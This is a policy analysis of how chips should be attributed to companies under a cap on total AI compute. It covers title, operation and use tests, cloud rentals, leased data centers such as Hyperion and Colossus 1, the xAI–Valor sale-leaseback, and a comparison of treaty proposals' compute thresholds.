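# Whose compute counts: attributing cloud rentals, affiliates and investors' clusters under a cap on total AI compute

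## Caps on total compute and whose compute counts

A cap on total AI compute is a legal limit on the computing capacity that one company or other actor may hold for artificial intelligence at any one time. Lawmakers already use computing power to regulate AI, but they nearly always measure it for one model at a time. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A cap on total compute would instead cover everything a company does with its chips, including training models, testing ideas and answering customers' queries. It therefore needs an attribution rule to determine which chips count toward which company's total. The rule would be trivial for a company that bought all its chips and kept them in its own building, but most leading AI developers rent chips, lease buildings from others,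 and take money from the firms that supply their compute.

### How to measure compute

In this literature, "compute" can mean either the hardware that AI development needs or the amount of calculation that goes into training a model (LawAI, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*). Calculation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Hardware is measured by its speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A cluster's speed is its capacity, and the total calculation it does over a period, such as a month, is its cumulative compute. A cap on training limits cumulative compute, while a cap on the hardware a company may hold limits capacity.

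Chips differ in speed, so policy writers convert them into a common currency, usually the H100, a data-center chip from Nvidia. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), define one H100-equivalent (H100e) as 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. The format matters because a chip works faster on shorter numbers. US export controls get around this with a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

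$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-accumulate steps (one multiplication and one addition) that the chip can do each second. An H100 does 495 trillion on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is $2 \times 495 \times 16 = 15{,}840$. On 8-bit numbers it does twice as many steps, but the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is the same. Regulators add up the TPP of each chip in a group to get the aggregate TPP, which is 253,440 for sixteen H100s.

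Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips, running at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, would need 7.3 days to perform $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to perform $10^{24}$. These units leave out memory and the links between chips, both of which affect how well a cluster trains a large model. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think operations per second matter more.

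### One training run or the whole stock

Suppose a company holds 100,000 H100e and keeps them half busy. In a year the chips would perform about $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. A law that bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP would stop the company from putting all of that into one model, but would still allow about 1,500 runs just under the limit. A cap of 50,000 H100e would halve the company's total compute at the same utilization, however it divided that compute among runs.

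That difference is the reason for proposing aggregate caps against a software-driven intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI researchers without new chips. Scher and colleagues describe a version that could yield far superhuman AI within months or a few years. The loop uses compute for small experiments, which test ideas before a large training run, and for inference (running finished models), which the AI researchers run on. Both can be split into small jobs that each stay below a per-run threshold, and the final model may stay below it too. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a developer whose large, regulated model discovers a more efficient design, and who then trains a successor with too little compute to trigger the law. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of current and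 former training thresholds, found that all of them are triggered by training compute and none attaches a duty to inference, so existing law does not cover the AI researchers themselves.

It is uncertain how much a cap would slow such a loop. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that trend continued, after two years a fixed cap of 100,000 H100e would permit what 900,000 H100e permitted at the start. The hope is that a cap would also slow the experiments that drive the trend, but its effect depends on how much research progress comes from compute and how much from ideas that need little testing.

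### What the published proposals limit

The proposal whose name most resembles a cap on holdings, Miotti's (2023) *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, instead caps the compute used to develop a single AI system. It would have states prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any AI system that took more than $10^{24}$ FLOP to develop, and systems above $10^{21}$ FLOP would come under safety regulation. "Possession" here refers to the AI system, not the chips. A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), defines the "global compute cap" as a cap on the computing power used to train one system. The treaty's only provision on hardware requires states to declare the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware". It doesn't define "large" or limit the size of these concentrations, so it would not cap how many chips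 a company owns.

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a hard limit of $10^{27}$ FLOP on the total compute behind any output of an AI model, and another of $10^{20}$ FLOP/s on the rate at which an AI system computes its outputs. The rate limit equals the top speed of about 100,000 H100s on 16-bit numbers, but it applies to each system rather than to a developer's total stock of chips. Aguirre defines a system as connected neural networks and other software, so a developer with the equivalent of 300,000 H100s could run three unconnected systems at full speed and stay within the limit. If a thousand copies of an AI researcher worked on one project, the limit would apply to their combined compute only if sharing files and messages counted as a connection.

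The limit on total compute in *Keep the Future Human* covers more than an ordinary count of training compute. The paper's *Appendixes* describe a "compute causal graph", which adds up every calculation that could have changed a given output. The total includes data preparation and fine-tuning. For a distilled model (a small model that learned from a larger one's outputs), it also includes the larger model's training. Where an AI system produced part of the input, the count also includes the calculations behind that system's output, and it stops only where a human made a significant change. On a natural reading, much of the compute used by automated researchers would count toward the model they end up producing. Trial models that people discard on the basis of human judgment don't count, although a research program consists largely of discarded trials.

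Aguirre also proposes that chips in a high-speed cluster capable of $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, should need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing, and that the hardware's custodian should report the total computation done on it. This reporting duty is the closest any of these proposals comes to an attribution rule. "Custodian" seems to mean whoever keeps the machines, which for rented chips would be the cloud provider, not the AI developer.

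Scher and colleagues apply their limits to runs and clusters. Their proposed agreement would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP, a lower limit aimed at models that predate the agreement. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need approval from inspectors. They define a run broadly enough to include large-scale searches over training settings, so a sweep of many small trials can count as one run. The hardware rule covers any set of chips above 16 H100e if the chips are in one place, exchange data between machines at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Each country would have 120 days to move these clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them, updated at least every 90 days.

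The register must list the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnects of the chips. It doesn't need to list their owners or users, because inspectors monitor what runs on the machines. The chips may stay in private hands, but someone with a small cluster may have to move it into a larger data center and use it remotely, which Scher and colleagues compare to ordinary cloud computing. Under this agreement, one company could hold a tenth of the world's AI chips if each cluster was registered and each run stayed below the limit. To address the research problem, they rely on legal bans on research that advances toward superintelligence and a whitelist of training methods. They concede that AI capable of automating AI development would also call for controls on inference, which would be more invasive.

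Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the thresholds in eight proposals for international agreements. Four give numbers: Aguirre's, the MIRI agreement, a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan by Miotti and co-authors that allows a thousand times more training compute than Miotti's earlier treaty. The other four concentrate on verification and leave the numbers open. The comparison sorts thresholds by unit and strictness, and has no row for a single company's total compute.

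| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed, monitored or reported above | What the limit attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, treaty (2023) | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{21}$ FLOP | An AI system, by the compute behind its development |
| *A Narrow Path* (2025) | $10^{27}$ FLOP; $10^{19}$ FLOP/s | $10^{25}$ FLOP; $10^{17}$ FLOP/s | Training compute; processing speed |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | $10^{25}$ FLOP | none given | Training compute |
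| Keep the Future Human (2025) | $10^{27}$ FLOP; $10^{20}$ FLOP/s | $10^{25}$ FLOP; $10^{18}$ FLOP/s | A model's output; an AI system's speed; for hardware checks, a cluster |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | $10^{24}$ FLOP; $10^{23}$ FLOP for post-training | $10^{22}$ FLOP; 16 H100e | A training run; a cluster |

Work from 2026 keeps to the same targets. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026) prohibits training above a threshold and tracks new chips into monitored data centers. If catastrophically dangerous systems already existed, it would also monitor inference, to detect forbidden work such as AI research, and would extend monitoring to even small clusters. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour reject a ban on new data centers in the United States because it "does not directly address the risks from AI". Such a ban would limit the number of sites, but a developer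 could still outbid its rivals for space in existing ones.

US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on clusters that exceeded both $10^{20}$ operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on the companies' own figures. None of these documents sets a numerical limit on how much compute one company may hold. The US remote access rule of November 2026, an export control, comes closer to doing so because it counts linked data centers together.

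### Regulating the model or the company

A cap on total compute regulates the developer, and people disagree about whether that is wise. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for regulating developers, though they propose something milder than a cap. They want safety rules to cover any company whose yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, exceeds a threshold.

Their argument starts from what went wrong with thresholds for models. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, a model that does better the more compute it spends on each answer, and o1-mini, a far smaller version that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. The bill would almost certainly have missed o1-mini. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold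 also covers more and more ordinary models. Caputo (2025) similarly argues that regulators could once predict roughly what a new model would do from the scale of its pretraining (the first and largest phase of training), but that evidence was growing that this period was ending.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that nobody has settled what training compute includes. It could cover the compute used to generate synthetic training data, runs that crashed and restarted from a checkpoint, and techniques that didn't work. If a deployed model keeps learning, all its use might count as training. States could settle these questions differently, and developers could adjust their accounting to stay just under the threshold. Companies are a more stable basis for regulation. Five to ten American firms build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and some of the risks, such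 as the handling of algorithmic secrets and sabotage by insiders, concern the firm as a whole. Financial and insurance regulators have long supervised at the company level.

The case against developer-level thresholds is that they usually rely on a firm's size and revenue, which are poor guides to what its models can do. Those measures work when a rule is meant to spare small firms, as when US workplace-safety law exempts businesses with ten or fewer employees from some record-keeping. But a small team with enough rented compute can train a dangerous model, and a corporation with 100,000 employees may never train one. A legislator worried about models that find software vulnerabilities would do better to test models for that ability.

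This objection applies less to compute holdings, because capacity affects what a developer can build more directly than payroll does. A company also knows its capacity before training starts, whereas test results arrive after training and evidence of wide use arrives after release. An aggregate cap avoids the difficult questions about synthetic data and crashed runs, because it covers the chips whatever they are used for.

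It is hard for outsiders to verify who is using AI compute. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10,000 H100e if nobody is hiding them, and that public sources trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Neither satellites nor public sources show who is using the chips in a given month. If the developer alone determines this, the cap depends on its honesty, and New York's earlier experience with AI rules suggests that compliance can nearly disappear when companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them.

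A cap also requires more precision than Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger. The trigger has to separate a few very large companies from everyone else, and a 20 percent error will seldom put one of them on the wrong side. Under a cap, even small errors matter, because a developer at its limit has a strong reason to look for chips that the rule attributes to somebody else, and every such chip adds capacity that the law was meant to forbid.

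### Seven tests for whose chips they are

A developer that rents every chip it uses has a total of zero if chips count toward their owner, and a total equal to its whole operation if they count toward their user. The law has to choose, or else count the chips toward both companies. Double counting closes some gaps, but then a cloud provider could reach its own cap merely by serving customers. The candidate tests are these:

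- *Title*: chips count toward the company that owns them.
- *Operation*: chips count toward the company that runs the machines and the data center.
- *Use*: chips count toward the company whose work they do.
- *Common ownership*: companies with the same parent, or with a shared owner above a set percentage, have one total.
- *Control*: a company's total includes the chips of any company that it can direct, through votes, board seats or contract.
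- *Influence*: the total also includes the chips of companies whose policy it can affect without directing them, or which can affect its own.
- *Joint action*: companies that agree to pursue AI work together have one total for as long as they do so.

The tests of title, operation and use connect a chip to a company, while the remaining tests connect one company to another. An attribution rule needs both kinds. If a cap counted every rented chip correctly but ignored ties between companies, a developer at its limit could found a second company and start again from zero.

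## Owner, operator and user: leased data centers and financing vehicles

A rack of AI chips can involve four companies. The landlord owns the building and usually supplies power and cooling. The owner has legal title to the chips. The operator runs the machines and keeps them secure, including by controlling who can log in. The user is the company whose jobs run on the chips.

OpenAI uses the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Oracle supplies the chips but leases its data centers from others, and it told investors that the "vast majority" of its capital spending went on computing equipment rather than land and buildings. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the campus had about 510,000 H100e in March 2026. That compute would all count toward Oracle under a test of title or operation, and toward OpenAI under a test of use.

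Some of the compute that Microsoft rents to its customers comes from smaller AI cloud companies, known as neoclouds, according to Epoch AI. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, earned 72 percent of its 2025 revenue from one customer, almost certainly Microsoft according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). CoreWeave is itself a tenant, with lease liabilities of about $8.4 billion at the end of 2025, according to a copy of its accounts on edgar.tools. A training run could therefore take place in one company's building, on CoreWeave's chips, under a contract with Microsoft, for a developer that has never dealt with CoreWeave. A use test has to follow the contracts past Microsoft to attribute that compute to the developer.

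In January 2025, a US export rule split the authorization for shipping chips to foreign data centers into a universal version, for companies with headquarters in the United States or a close ally, and a national version, for companies from most other countries. If a data center's landlord, chip owner and operator came from different countries, the terms depended on which of them applied for the authorization. The government abandoned the rule that May.

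### Who owns the chips

Google owns more AI compute than any other company, about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 or a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the total in Epoch AI's fullest calculation, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's newsletter gives "about two-thirds" for the same five, so the share is uncertain by at least a few percentage points.

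The estimates start from chip makers' sales and divide them among the buyers. Nvidia says that its largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. For 2025 this gives Microsoft about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta 13 percent, and Amazon and Google 9 percent each. Big customers pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is slightly higher than their share of the revenue. If they make up a share $h$ of the market and get a discount $d$, a dollar of theirs buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

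$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

With $h$ at 50 percent and $d$ between 5 and 10 percent, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06, and Microsoft's 21 percent of revenue becomes roughly 22 percent of the chips. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the institute instead mostly counts chips already running in known data centers, so the figure lags behind deliveries.

Epoch AI assigns ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria", because it wants to describe which companies control the world's compute. If outside investors own part of a cluster through a joint venture, Epoch counts the whole cluster as the technology company's. If a developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch counts them as the cloud company's. These conventions are closer to an operation test than a title test, and the 71 percent would probably be lower if Epoch counted each investor's share as the investor's.

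The ownership data also assign all of Google's custom chips, called TPUs, to Google. That was reasonable for 2025, but Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, plans to sell them to outside customers, including Anthropic. If Anthropic buys TPUs it would otherwise have rented, its total under a title test rises from almost nothing, even though it runs the same jobs on the same kind of chip.

### Who uses them

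In September 2026 Epoch AI published matching estimates of use in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI lab) and SpaceXAI (xAI's name since SpaceX bought it). "Use" means the capacity available to a developer for research, training and inference, whether or not the chips are busy. It excludes chips that a parent company rents to outsiders or assigns to other work. The estimates therefore cover the same quantity that a cap on capacity would limit, but for a lab rather than for the company that owns it.

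The evidence varies widely by developer. OpenAI disclosed that its computing fleet had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from that figure by assuming that OpenAI added chip models in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them. A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. For Anthropic, the main source is a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. The memo implies that Anthropic had roughly three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, but its reported cloud bill was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, a late burst of growth or an error in the memo could explain the gap.

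The table gives owned and used compute at the end of 2025, in millions of H100e. Ranges are 90 percent intervals.

| Developer | Owned | Used |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Anthropic | almost none | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Google | 4.98 (4.25–5.85), whole company | 1.58 (1.01–2.55), Google DeepMind |
| Meta | 2.31 (1.87–2.84), whole company | 1.00 (0.61–1.64), Meta Superintelligence Labs |
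| SpaceXAI | about 0.55 | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) |

The launch article gives 615,000 H100e for SpaceXAI's use, and the documentation behind the table gives 635,000.

If a law capped every developer at 1 million H100e and counted chips toward their owners, Google and Meta would be far over the limit. OpenAI and Anthropic would have totals close to zero and could keep growing without restriction, although together they used about 2.9 million H100e, nearly half of what all five developers used. If chips counted toward their users instead, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would probably be over the limit. Meta's lab would be just under it at an estimated 996,000, but the interval around that estimate is too wide for an outsider to tell whether Meta was breaking the law.

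Much of the gap between the columns for Google comes from chips that aren't running yet. Epoch AI assumes that about 69 percent of the chips Google owned were in operation, which is 3.42 million H100e. Google's chief financial officer said that around half of its machine-learning compute served Google Cloud, and the institute guesses that DeepMind's models took 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half:

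$$3.42 \times (0.50 \times 0.35 + 0.50 \times 0.57) \approx 1.6 \text{ million H100e}$$

The 35 and 57 percent figures are the weak points of the calculation. They help explain why the interval for DeepMind is about as wide as the estimate for DeepMind, while the interval for Google as a whole is only a third as wide as the estimate for Google. A regulator could narrow the range by asking Google for its internal allocation records, but Google could change those figures by moving jobs between departments.

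The remaining 1.56 million H100e, more than Anthropic's whole fleet, were chips in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. Under a title test, they count from the day ownership transfers, but under a test of operation or use, they count only once somebody switches them on. Under either of the latter tests, a developer could stockpile chips while staying under its limit, then exceed the limit within weeks of deciding to. Storing chips is expensive because they lose value quickly and earn nothing, so few companies would do this for ordinary commercial reasons. Under a cap, though, the stockpile would also be valuable as a reserve of compute that doesn't count toward the limit. A use test therefore needs a supplementary rule for chips that nobody is using.

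Google and Meta also run AI that has little to do with frontier models. The user estimates assign about half of Meta's running chips to its AI lab and the rest to systems that choose posts and advertisements. If a cap exempted those systems, about 0.8 million H100e of Meta's compute would have gone uncounted. Many of those chips could train a language model instead, since Meta's recommendation systems use the same kind of neural network and many of the same GPUs. It is safer to count the chips regardless of their use, though that means regulating an advertising business that isn't expected to cause an intelligence explosion.

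### Whose use is it when a cloud company runs the model?

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines and sells access to them, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic's. The cloud company owns and operates the machines, but either side could count as the user. Epoch AI follows the developers' accounts. Anthropic pays for this compute and books all the revenue, so Epoch's figure of 1.19 million H100e for Anthropic probably includes it. OpenAI didn't pay for the compute behind Microsoft's products and booked only 20 percent of the revenue, so its figure of 1.74 million probably leaves that compute out. By Epoch's estimates, the choice affects roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total and could add up to a quarter, or about 435,000 H100e, to OpenAI's.

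A legal rule shouldn't copy this method. If chips counted toward whoever paid for them, Anthropic could lower its total by adopting OpenAI's contract terms, without changing anything in the data center. Counting them toward the company that made the model would be harder to avoid, but it would add chips that the developer can't redirect. As Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out, OpenAI has no operational control over the machines behind Microsoft's service. It couldn't move them from customer queries to AI research.

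That matters because the main argument for an aggregate cap is that a developer could shift its whole fleet from serving customers to automated research. By that reasoning, whoever can decide what the chips do next should count as the user. Microsoft can redirect the chips behind its OpenAI service, and it has its own AI lab that could use them. But the power to redirect chips is harder to observe than a job running on them, and the regulator would have to read contracts to find it.

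### A leased building: Hyperion

Under the US accounting standard for leases, ASC 842, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer the right to control an identified asset for a period in exchange for payment. The customer has control if it gets substantially all the economic benefit of the asset and can direct how and for what purpose the asset is used. It must then record a "right-of-use asset" and a liability for the payments on its balance sheet, even if the landlord holds legal title. It may choose to leave out leases of a year or less. This control test resembles a use test for compute, and many of the companies that a cap would cover already apply it.

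Ownership of an empty data center building is weak evidence of who owns the chips later installed in it. In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced a joint venture to develop and own Hyperion, a data center campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns 20 percent. The two sides agreed to fund about $27 billion of development costs, which cover the buildings and "long-lived power, cooling, and connectivity infrastructure" but don't list chips. Meta will lease all the facilities once they are complete, for an initial four years with options to extend, and it also manages the construction and the property.

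If Meta buys the chips itself, Hyperion is an easy case, because Meta would own, operate and use them. Epoch AI gives Hyperion as a future example of compute that others may own jointly with a technology company, but on Meta's description the joint ownership covers only the building and its infrastructure. A title test that asked who owns the data center, rather than the chips, would count the whole campus toward a venture whose majority owner is a set of investment funds, and none of it toward Meta. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues registers facilities and the chips in them without naming owners, so a regulator that based a cap on such a register would need a separate record of who holds title to each chip.

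An operation test has a similar problem with buildings. Meta is the property manager at Hyperion, but in many leased data centers the landlord's staff run the power and cooling while the tenant runs the servers, so either could be called the operator. The rule should treat whoever administers the servers as the operator, since a landlord can cut off the electricity but can't choose what the chips compute. Even then, a developer could hire a contractor to administer its servers and claim that the contractor was the operator. To prevent this, the test would have to treat the contractor as the agent of whoever gives it instructions, which would make it hard to distinguish from a use test.

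Meta's accounting for Hyperion would be useless for a cap. Longport's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!*, which relies on reporting by The Information, describes the venture as a "variable interest entity", a company whose voting shares don't show who controls it. US accounting rules put such an entity on the books of its "primary beneficiary", the company that directs its most important activities and has a significant share of its gains or losses. Meta concluded that it wasn't the primary beneficiary, so it left the venture's assets and debts off its balance sheet. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, flagged the judgment.

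Meta carries some of the landlord's risk. It guaranteed the value of the campus for the first 16 years of operation, so if it ends a lease and the campus is worth too little, it may owe the venture a payment, up to a ceiling. Lenders competed to finance the project because of this guarantee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). Meta announced a similar venture with BlackRock for a data center in El Paso, Texas, again with an 80/20 split and four-year leases, which Meta can extend four times to a total of 20 years. Whether Meta consolidates these ventures depends on who bears losses on the land and buildings, while a compute cap applies to the machines inside. Meta will record its right to use the buildings as a lease, but the amount reflects the rent over the expected term, so a four-year lease and a 20-year lease of the same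 campus give very different numbers for the same computing capacity.

### A leased building with the chips inside: Colossus 1

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center near Memphis, Tennessee, that SpaceX acquired when it bought xAI. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about 280,000 H100 equivalents. The deal also includes part of the newer Colossus 2, and Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

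The chips at Colossus 1 count toward SpaceX under a title test and toward Anthropic under a use test. SpaceX is probably also the operator, unless the contract lets Anthropic's staff administer the servers. By mid-2026 SpaceX's fleet at both sites had reached about 1.4 million H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI could use about 1.1 million of that. Under a title test, SpaceX would exceed a cap of 1.2 million because of chips that a competitor was using. It could comply by selling Colossus 1 to a landlord who rented it to Anthropic, but the sale would not change the total number of chips, the jobs they ran or the developer using them.

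Lease accounting probably gives the same answer as the use test here. A whole data center is an identified asset, and Anthropic gets substantially all of its output, so the contract would count as a lease if Anthropic also decides what the machines do. In ordinary cloud rental, the provider can usually move a customer's work to other machines, so the contract isn't tied to particular chips. Accountants therefore treat it as a service, and the customer reports an expense but no asset. Two developers with 280,000 H100e each, one in a dedicated building and the other spread through a cloud provider's fleet, would have quite different balance sheets.

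A cap that borrowed the accounting test would give developers a reason to rewrite their contracts to avoid it. A provider could reserve the right to swap machines. The standard disregards such a right unless the provider could use it in practice and would gain from doing so, but both conditions may well hold in a large fleet of identical servers. Developers could also rent for a year at a time. The cap therefore has to measure rented capacity directly, however the contract is classified in the accounts.

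### Selling the chips and renting them back: xAI and Valor

A developer that owns its chips can sell them to an investor and immediately rent them back, which accountants call a sale and leaseback. The developer raises cash and keeps using the chips without interruption. Under a pure title test, which counts only the chips a developer legally owns, the sold chips would also stop counting toward its total. A developer with 500,000 H100e and a cap of 500,000 could sell and lease back its whole fleet, then start buying another 500,000 the next day.

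According to Fortune (2026), xAI's subsidiary CTC sold GPUs to entities of Valor Equity Partners, a private investment firm, and leased them back for use in its own data centers. The Valor entities collected about $885 million from their leases in 2025 and another $857 million in the first two months of 2026. Sriram reported that SpaceX disclosed more than $20 billion of lease obligations to Valor entities in the filing for its stock market listing. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

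SpaceX's auditor, PwC, refused to treat the transaction as a sale. Under the accounting rules, a sale and leaseback counts as a sale only if the buyer gets control of the asset. PwC concluded that CTC had kept effective control of the GPUs and called the arrangement a "failed sale leaseback", in which the seller keeps the asset on its books and reports the buyer's cash as a loan. JBizNews' *Musk Ally Gracias Poised for $100 Billion SpaceX Windfall* reports that SpaceX had to record about $9 billion in debt, and describes Valor as in effect a secured lender, with SpaceX guaranteeing the obligations.

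This case is the best precedent in lease accounting for an attribution rule. The auditor, which had access to the contracts, considered who controlled the machines and not just who had bought them. An attribution rule could apply the same principle, so that transferring chips doesn't reduce a developer's total while the developer still controls them.

The principle applies because CTC had the GPUs first and then tried to sell them. It may not cover a case where investors set up a company, called a special-purpose vehicle, that borrows money, buys chips directly from Nvidia and rents them all to one developer for most of their useful life. The vehicle holds title and the developer reports a lease. The developer has sold nothing, so there may be no failed sale for an auditor to find. A rule based on who controls the machines would treat both cases the same way, but a rule that only reverses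 failed sales would catch Valor's deal and miss the vehicle that buys new chips.

| Arrangement | Title to the chips | Operation | Use | Accounting treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's chips at Abilene | Oracle | Oracle | OpenAI | Oracle reports the chips it owns |
| Hyperion, if Meta buys the chips | Meta | Meta | Meta | Meta reports the chips, and a lease of the campus |
| Colossus 1 since May 2026 | SpaceX | SpaceX, probably | Anthropic | Anthropic reports a lease if it directs the machines |
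| CTC's sale and leaseback | Valor entities, on paper | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, unless SpaceX rents the chips out | SpaceX keeps the chips on its books and reports a loan |
| Vehicle that buys new chips for one developer | the vehicle | the developer, usually | the developer | the developer usually reports a lease |

Chips can also be leased and then sublet. Outside investors already own part of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI assigns to xAI "for simplicity", and SpaceX has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026. If investors own some of those GPUs, SpaceX leases them from an investment firm, runs them and rents them to Google, already the world's largest owner of AI chips. Under lease accounting, a company that sublets an asset generally keeps its own lease on its books, and the subtenant reports one too, so both could record the same chips. This double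 reporting does no harm in financial accounts, but the rules of a cap would have to specify which lease counts.

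## Counting rented cloud capacity

Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 covers particular chips in a particular building, but in ordinary cloud rental the provider can move a customer's jobs from one machine to another. To count this compute toward the customer, a regulator has to add up the computing power rented instead of listing chips by serial number. It also has to decide which contracts give a customer enough control over the chips for their compute to count.

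### What a cloud customer rents

A *reserved cluster* is a fixed number of chips that a customer pays for over a fixed term, often a year or more, whether or not it uses them. During the term, the provider can't give the chips to anyone else. This is the form of renting closest to owning, so the whole cluster, including idle chips, should count toward the customer from the day the customer can log in.

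With *on-demand capacity*, the customer starts and stops machines as it likes and pays by the hour or second, with no guarantee that the provider will have chips available later. These chips should count toward the customer's total for as long as it has them running, even though it has no right to them afterwards, because while a job runs the customer decides what the chips compute, just as it would on a reserved cluster. If they didn't count, a developer at its limit could move its small research experiments, which are short enough to suit this kind of rental, onto on-demand chips and keep its reserved chips for large training runs.

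*Interruptible capacity* is cheaper because the provider can take the chips back at short notice, often within minutes. A training run can resume afterwards if it regularly saves its progress, and a small experiment can start again. These chips should also count while the customer has them. Otherwise a provider could keep a year of a developer's rented chips out of the count by labelling them "interruptible" and never taking them back.

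A customer with paid access to a *hosted model* sends a question or document to a model on the provider's machines and gets an answer, usually paying by the amount of text. The customer can't choose what program the chips run, so it can't train a model on them. These chips should count toward the total of the company that decides what they do, not the customer's. The customer's share would also be hard to measure, because the number of operations behind an answer depends on the model's size and on how many queries the provider processes together, and providers often keep both secret.

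This exclusion would let a developer at its limit pay a rival for access to a strong model and set thousands of copies to work on its own research. If the rival is close to the same cap, it at least has less compute left for itself. But the host could also be a cloud company far below its limit, running a model that anyone can download. The developer would then get extra research done on chips whose use the cap wasn't limiting.

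The exclusion should therefore cover only the ordinary case of sending queries to somebody else's model. A customer that supplies its own model, or pays the provider to train one on its data, is choosing the computation, so the chips should count toward its total even if it never logs in to them. Guaranteed throughput, where the provider sets machines aside so that the customer can always get answers at an agreed rate, is harder to classify. A compute cap need not cover a bank that buys this for its help desk, but an AI developer that buys it to run automated researchers around the clock is doing what the cap is supposed to limit. It would be reasonable to count guaranteed throughput only toward companies that develop AI. The US remote access rule of November 2026 also goes beyond direct use of the chips. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access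 To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it requires a license for using remote access to train or supply models for companies tied to China and other restricted countries.

### Capacity and cumulative compute

The cumulative compute of a rental is the product of four numbers:

$$C = N \times P \times u \times t$$

$N$ is the number of chips, $P$ is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, $u$ is utilization (the share of peak speed that the jobs reach), and $t$ is the time the chips are active, in seconds. The capacity of the rental is just $N \times P$.

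Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, at 40 percent utilization. Each chip has a peak speed of $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s, so

$$10{,}000 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 2{,}592{,}000 \approx 1.0 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

If all of this went into one model, the model would just exceed the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. At 30 percent utilization, the total would be $7.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, below the threshold. The provider's billing records show how many chips the customer had, of what type and for how long. They may not show utilization, which depends on the customer's software, so a regulator would often have to rely on the customer's own figure. Capacity doesn't depend on utilization, so it is much easier to check.

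One developer rents 120,000 H100s for a month, and another rents 10,000 H100s for twelve months. Both have paid for 120,000 chip-months, and at the same utilization both perform about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. But the first has twelve times the capacity, $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP/s compared with $9.9 \times 10^{18}$. Besides its capacity trigger of $10^{20}$ operations per second, US Executive Order 14110 had a trigger of $10^{26}$ FLOP for training a model, as Caputo notes. Both developers would have crossed the training trigger if they used all their compute to train one model. Only a data center with all 120,000 chips would have crossed the capacity trigger.

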